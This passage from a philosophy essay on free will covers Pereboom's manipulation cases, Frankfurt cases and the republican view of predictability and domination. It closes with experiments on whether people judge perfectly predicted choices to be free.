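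An incompatibilist will answer that List is in only one of the six states, and that a description which leaves this out doesn't give him another option. If it did, a die would have alternatives too, because "someone shook it and threw it" is consistent with six results even if the laws fix which one comes up. List agrees that the point about levels applies to systems in general. On his account, the die has no choice because we have no good reason to explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires. This distinguishes him from the die, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks free will requires more than one possible future for the exact state he is in.

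Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion to van Inwagen's by a different route. In all four of his cases, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, after weighing them in the way that compatibilists require:

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
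- **Case 3:** His family and community trained him to reason that way.
- **Case 4:** He grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in Case 1. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He means responsibility in the demanding sense called basic desert, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines in terms of deserving praise or blame.

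The neuroscientists presumably know what Plum will do, but the argument doesn't depend on their knowledge. Pereboom expects the same verdict if we replace them with a machine that came into existence by accident, so that nobody foresees anything. Some compatibilists look for a difference between the cases, such as the interference minutes before the murder in Case 1. Michael McKenna instead takes the cases in reverse. If we start with an open mind about whether Plum deserves blame in Case 4, and the cases really don't differ, we should keep an open mind about Case 1. The argument is about what Plum deserves and doesn't show that he lacks agency, since on either view he has goals and would presumably have spared Ms White if killing her had stopped serving them.

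Rejecting determinism doesn't obviously protect agency either. *Freedom and Unpredictability* (Garnett 2013) discusses a case of van Inwagen's in which Alice has to decide whether to lie, and nothing in the past determines her choice. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe a thousand times to its state a minute earlier, and lets it run again each time. Suppose she tells the truth in 700 replays and lies in 300. Her character and reasons were the same every time, so her choice seems to have been a matter of chance, and chance gives her no control.

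Garnett adds that such openness carries a risk. Suppose a madman will kill your family on the count of ten unless you press a button that gives ten pounds to a good charity, and he has reached nine. You press it, as anybody could have predicted. If freedom requires that you might not have pressed it, then freedom requires some chance that your family dies for no reason. Helen Steward, the libertarian whose work Garnett is discussing, thinks this risk is worth taking because nobody could be an agent without it. Garnett objects that only someone who is already a libertarian will accept that. The example also counts against premise 2, since you were certain to press the button, yet few people would deny that you chose to.

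Both kinds of incompatibilist are minorities among professional philosophers. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, which List cites to show that most philosophers are compatibilists, about 19 per cent accepted or leaned toward libertarianism and 11 per cent toward the view that there is no free will.

### Foreseeing and steering

Garnett does think, however, that unpredictability is relevant to freedom. To control someone, you have to know how they will respond to threats, offers and arguments, so the better you can predict them, the easier they are to control. His example comes from Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and tells the robber to go ahead, because he loves his children. Threats no longer work on him. Garnett points out that irrationality alone doesn't protect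 the man, because a robber with a manual for the drug could look up "safe-opening" and find out what to say to make him open the safe.

The strongest practical argument for fearing prediction doesn't depend on any theory of determinism. It relies on what political philosophers call the republican idea of freedom, on which you are free if other people can't easily interfere with you, not just if they happen to leave you alone. Garnett concludes that a fully predictable person is open to domination and so is unfree in at least one important sense. He doesn't require every act to be unpredictable, only that the person as a whole be hard enough to predict.

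His claim needs a qualification, though. A forecast alone gives me no power over you, just as predicting an eclipse gives an astronomer no power over it. To steer you, I need to know what you *would* do under various conditions and be able to bring about one that leads to the result I want. If a man is certain to refuse whatever anyone does to him, the robber can predict him perfectly and still fail to get the safe open. Predictability exposes people to control only when someone else can influence what they do. Legal rights and the ability to see through bad arguments, which Garnett also lists as protections, work by denying others that kind of influence.

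In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a predictor who can control another person's choice but doesn't. Suppose Black wants Jones to vote for Green. Black can tell from an early sign in Jones's brain how Jones is about to decide, and has a device that will make Jones choose Green if the sign points to anyone else. Jones thinks about the candidates, prefers Green and votes for her, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for his vote, although he could not have done otherwise, because Black played no part in bringing it about.

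Incompatibilists such as Robert Kane and David Widerker have questioned the early sign. If it is infallible because Jones's brain has already determined his decision, then Frankfurt has assumed that a determined decision can be free. If it is fallible, Jones could still have decided otherwise after showing it. This is a serious objection to Frankfurt's argument that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. But foreseeing Jones's decision is still different from controlling it. Jones voted for Green because he preferred her, and he would have done the same if Black had been absent.

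Jones has still lost something, because Black would have taken over if Jones's opinion of Green had changed. He could vote as he wanted only because Black wanted the same vote. On the republican view, he was unfree the whole time. The device made him unfree, since with only the forecast Black could have done nothing except wait for the result.

### How people judge a perfect forecast

Experiments suggest that most people also distinguish prediction from manipulation. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, described to participants future brain scanners that predict every decision perfectly. Most participants thought that people would still have free will and responsibility, except when scientists in the scenario could also manipulate decisions. Results were similar when the scenario emphasised that the mind is physical, and when it featured mindreaders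 instead of scanners.

Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports results from an experiment in which students at Georgia State University read a story about a woman called Jill, who wears a scanner in a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists use the scanner to predict everything she decides before she is aware of deciding, including her votes for president and governor. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. They can't alter her brain activity.

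Of the 122 students whose answers the researchers analysed, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 9 per cent agreed that people wouldn't really make choices if the technology existed. Students who thought the technology would remove free will also tended to think it would make people's beliefs, desires and reasons irrelevant to what they did. Nahmias and Thompson conclude that people worry about a prediction when it seems to bypass someone's reasons.

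Another group of 166 read a version in which the neuroscientists could change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When the neuroscientists changed a decision, 80 per cent said that she lacked free will. When they could have changed her vote but didn't, 74 per cent agreed that she had voted of her own free will, compared with 91 per cent in the original story. In that case Jill is in much the same position as Jones, and some of these participants may have been reacting to the neuroscientists' power over her.

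Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubt that such answers mean what they seem to. Drawing on six experiments, they argue that people bring their own idea of free will, as something the past doesn't determine, into the scenario and picture it differently as a result. A participant may read that the predictions are 100 per cent accurate and still imagine that Jill could have voted differently at the last moment with her brain in exactly the same state. In that case, the participant's answer doesn't show whether they think a determined choice can be free.

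Nahmias and Thompson's data are some evidence against Rose and colleagues' view. About 80 per cent of their students thought that the technology was possible, and none of the doubters mentioned souls or free will as the obstacle. About 66 per cent agreed that the technology would show that particular brain states cause each decision. If people were protecting Jill's freedom by denying that her brain caused her vote, those who disagreed should have been more likely to call her free, but they were not. Rose and colleagues could still be right, because someone can believe that brain states cause decisions without believing that those states leave only one decision possible.

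If they are, the experiments can't show that ordinary people are compatibilists, but they may still count against premise 2. A participant who accepted the scanner's perfect record, and imagined only that Jill *could* have acted against its prediction, still judged a correctly predicted choice to be free.
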